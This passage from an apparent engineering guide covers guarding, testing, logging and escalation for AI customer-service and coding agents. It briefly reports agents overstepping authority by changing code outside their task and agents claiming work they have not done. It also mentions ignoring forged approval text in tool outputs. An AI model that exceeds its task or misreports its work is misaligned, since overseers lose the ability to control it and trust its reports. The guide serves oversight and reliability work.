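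Users most often proposed better instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of proposed remedies). Instructions are easy to try, but many of the failures in earlier experiments occurred even though the prompt already contained the rule. For agents that overstepped their authority, users more often proposed changing permissions, which can block the action itself. One participant, whose agent had changed code outside the task, began reviewing every change before accepting it "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

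### Which steps to guard

A hard guard makes the most sense for steps that are difficult to undo or that the company must be able to prove it took. The developer of a refund agent might divide the work like this.

| Step | Who controls it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying identity | The program refuses account changes without it | Auditors may ask for proof, and a skipped check rarely affects the outcome |
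| Issuing a refund | The program checks the amount, the owner of the order and any required approval | The money may be hard to recover |
| Confirming a cancellation | The program won't close the case without it | The customer may rely on a false confirmation |
| Choosing which orders to look up | The model | A needless look-up of the customer's own orders does little harm |
| Writing to the customer | The model, but the program inserts any legal notice | Wording can vary, except where the law fixes it |

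Refund amounts deserve particular attention because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests of 15 models reported in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The newest models, however, broke far fewer rules overall.

The program should get its evidence from the company's systems, since the agent's statements may be wrong. LEANGUARD accepts a customer's confirmation only if the customer gave it on a trusted screen for that exact action, and each confirmation works only once. The text "the customer has approved this" in a tool's output has no effect. A similar check, comparing the approver's account with the list of managers, would have caught Claude Opus 4.8's mistake about who had approved the expense in the HANDBOOK.md finance task.

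Some rules can't be reduced to such a comparison. For example, deciding whether a customer's hardship justifies an exception requires judgment, and a guard can only make sure that the right person has made the decision.

### Testing with repeated runs

A single successful run is poor evidence that an agent will follow a procedure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* runs every task five times. It also rewords each request in five ways, changes the format of the tools' data, and makes tools fail at random with 20% probability. Performance held up well when tools failed or formats changed, but several models did noticeably worse on reworded requests. Developers should therefore test agents on the different ways customers phrase the same request.

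For each task with observed success rate $\hat p$, the study measures the consistency of outcomes as:

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Combining such measures, the study found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. It recommends that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

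Five runs are far too few to find rare slips. If an agent skips a check in 2% of runs, five runs have only a 10% chance of showing it, and the developer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. A slip in one run out of 200 would require about 600. It is therefore much easier to show through repeated tests that an agent is unreliable than to show that it is reliable enough for an irreversible step.

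Developers can make some tests more efficient by introducing faults deliberately. To find out whether an agent checks that a cancellation took effect, a developer can have the cancellation tool report success without changing the database. Every run then tests that step, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a rare natural failure. The test should measure how often the agent follows the procedure as well as how often it succeeds.

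### What to log and when to involve a person

The log should come from the program that executes the calls, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. For each step, it should contain the call with its arguments, the tool's result, any refusal and the rule behind it, and the model's reasoning if available. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and guards, since a change in any of them can change the agent's behaviour. Elkoussy and Perez's rules work on recorded runs, so a company that discovers a new kind of slip can write a rule for it and search its old logs.

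LEANGUARD also records each approved call before the tool runs. If the connection fails during a refund, the refund may already have gone out, so the program uses this record to block the agent from issuing it again until someone finds out what happened.

People can't usefully read every log in full, and users find serious failures hard to notice. To address this, Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users the planned steps before a run, grouping actions by goal during it, and providing independent evidence, such as screenshots, afterwards. They didn't test these proposals.

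An agent should hand a case to a person when a guard has blocked the same action two or three times, when the rule requires judgment, or when repeated runs give different answers on a high-stakes decision. Asking too often is also a failure, but the survey participants rated its severity 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. It therefore seems reasonable to accept some unnecessary questions when actions are irreversible.

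The program must also leave the case in a safe state. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can do harm, for instance after it cancels a flight but before it books the replacement. The developer has to decide in advance whether the program should undo the first step, complete the second, or hold both until a person takes over.

### What to retest when the model changes

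Guards and checkers that help one model may hurt another. With the four airline guards, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the model did worse on three tasks where a guard had intervened. These results come from a single set of five runs per task, so the overall gain is less certain than GPT-4o-mini's. In *DeReAct*, a context manager that helped Sonnet made Opus less accurate.

After switching to a new model, the developer should therefore rerun the same tasks several times, with and without each checker. Demonstrations, reminders and output formats need the same comparison, because they may have been necessary for the old model but the new one may copy them too literally. The developer should also recount the checkers' wrong refusals, since the new model may take valid routes that the old one never tried.

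The company should keep hard guards on irreversible and audited steps even if the new model never triggers them in testing. Guards that block nothing add little overhead, and a few hundred clean runs can't rule out an error that occurs once in a thousand runs. The guards need retesting whenever the policy or a tool changes. In a test on the retail tasks, Reddy and colleagues' guards duplicated checks that the shop's tools already made, and a coding error made them block corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.
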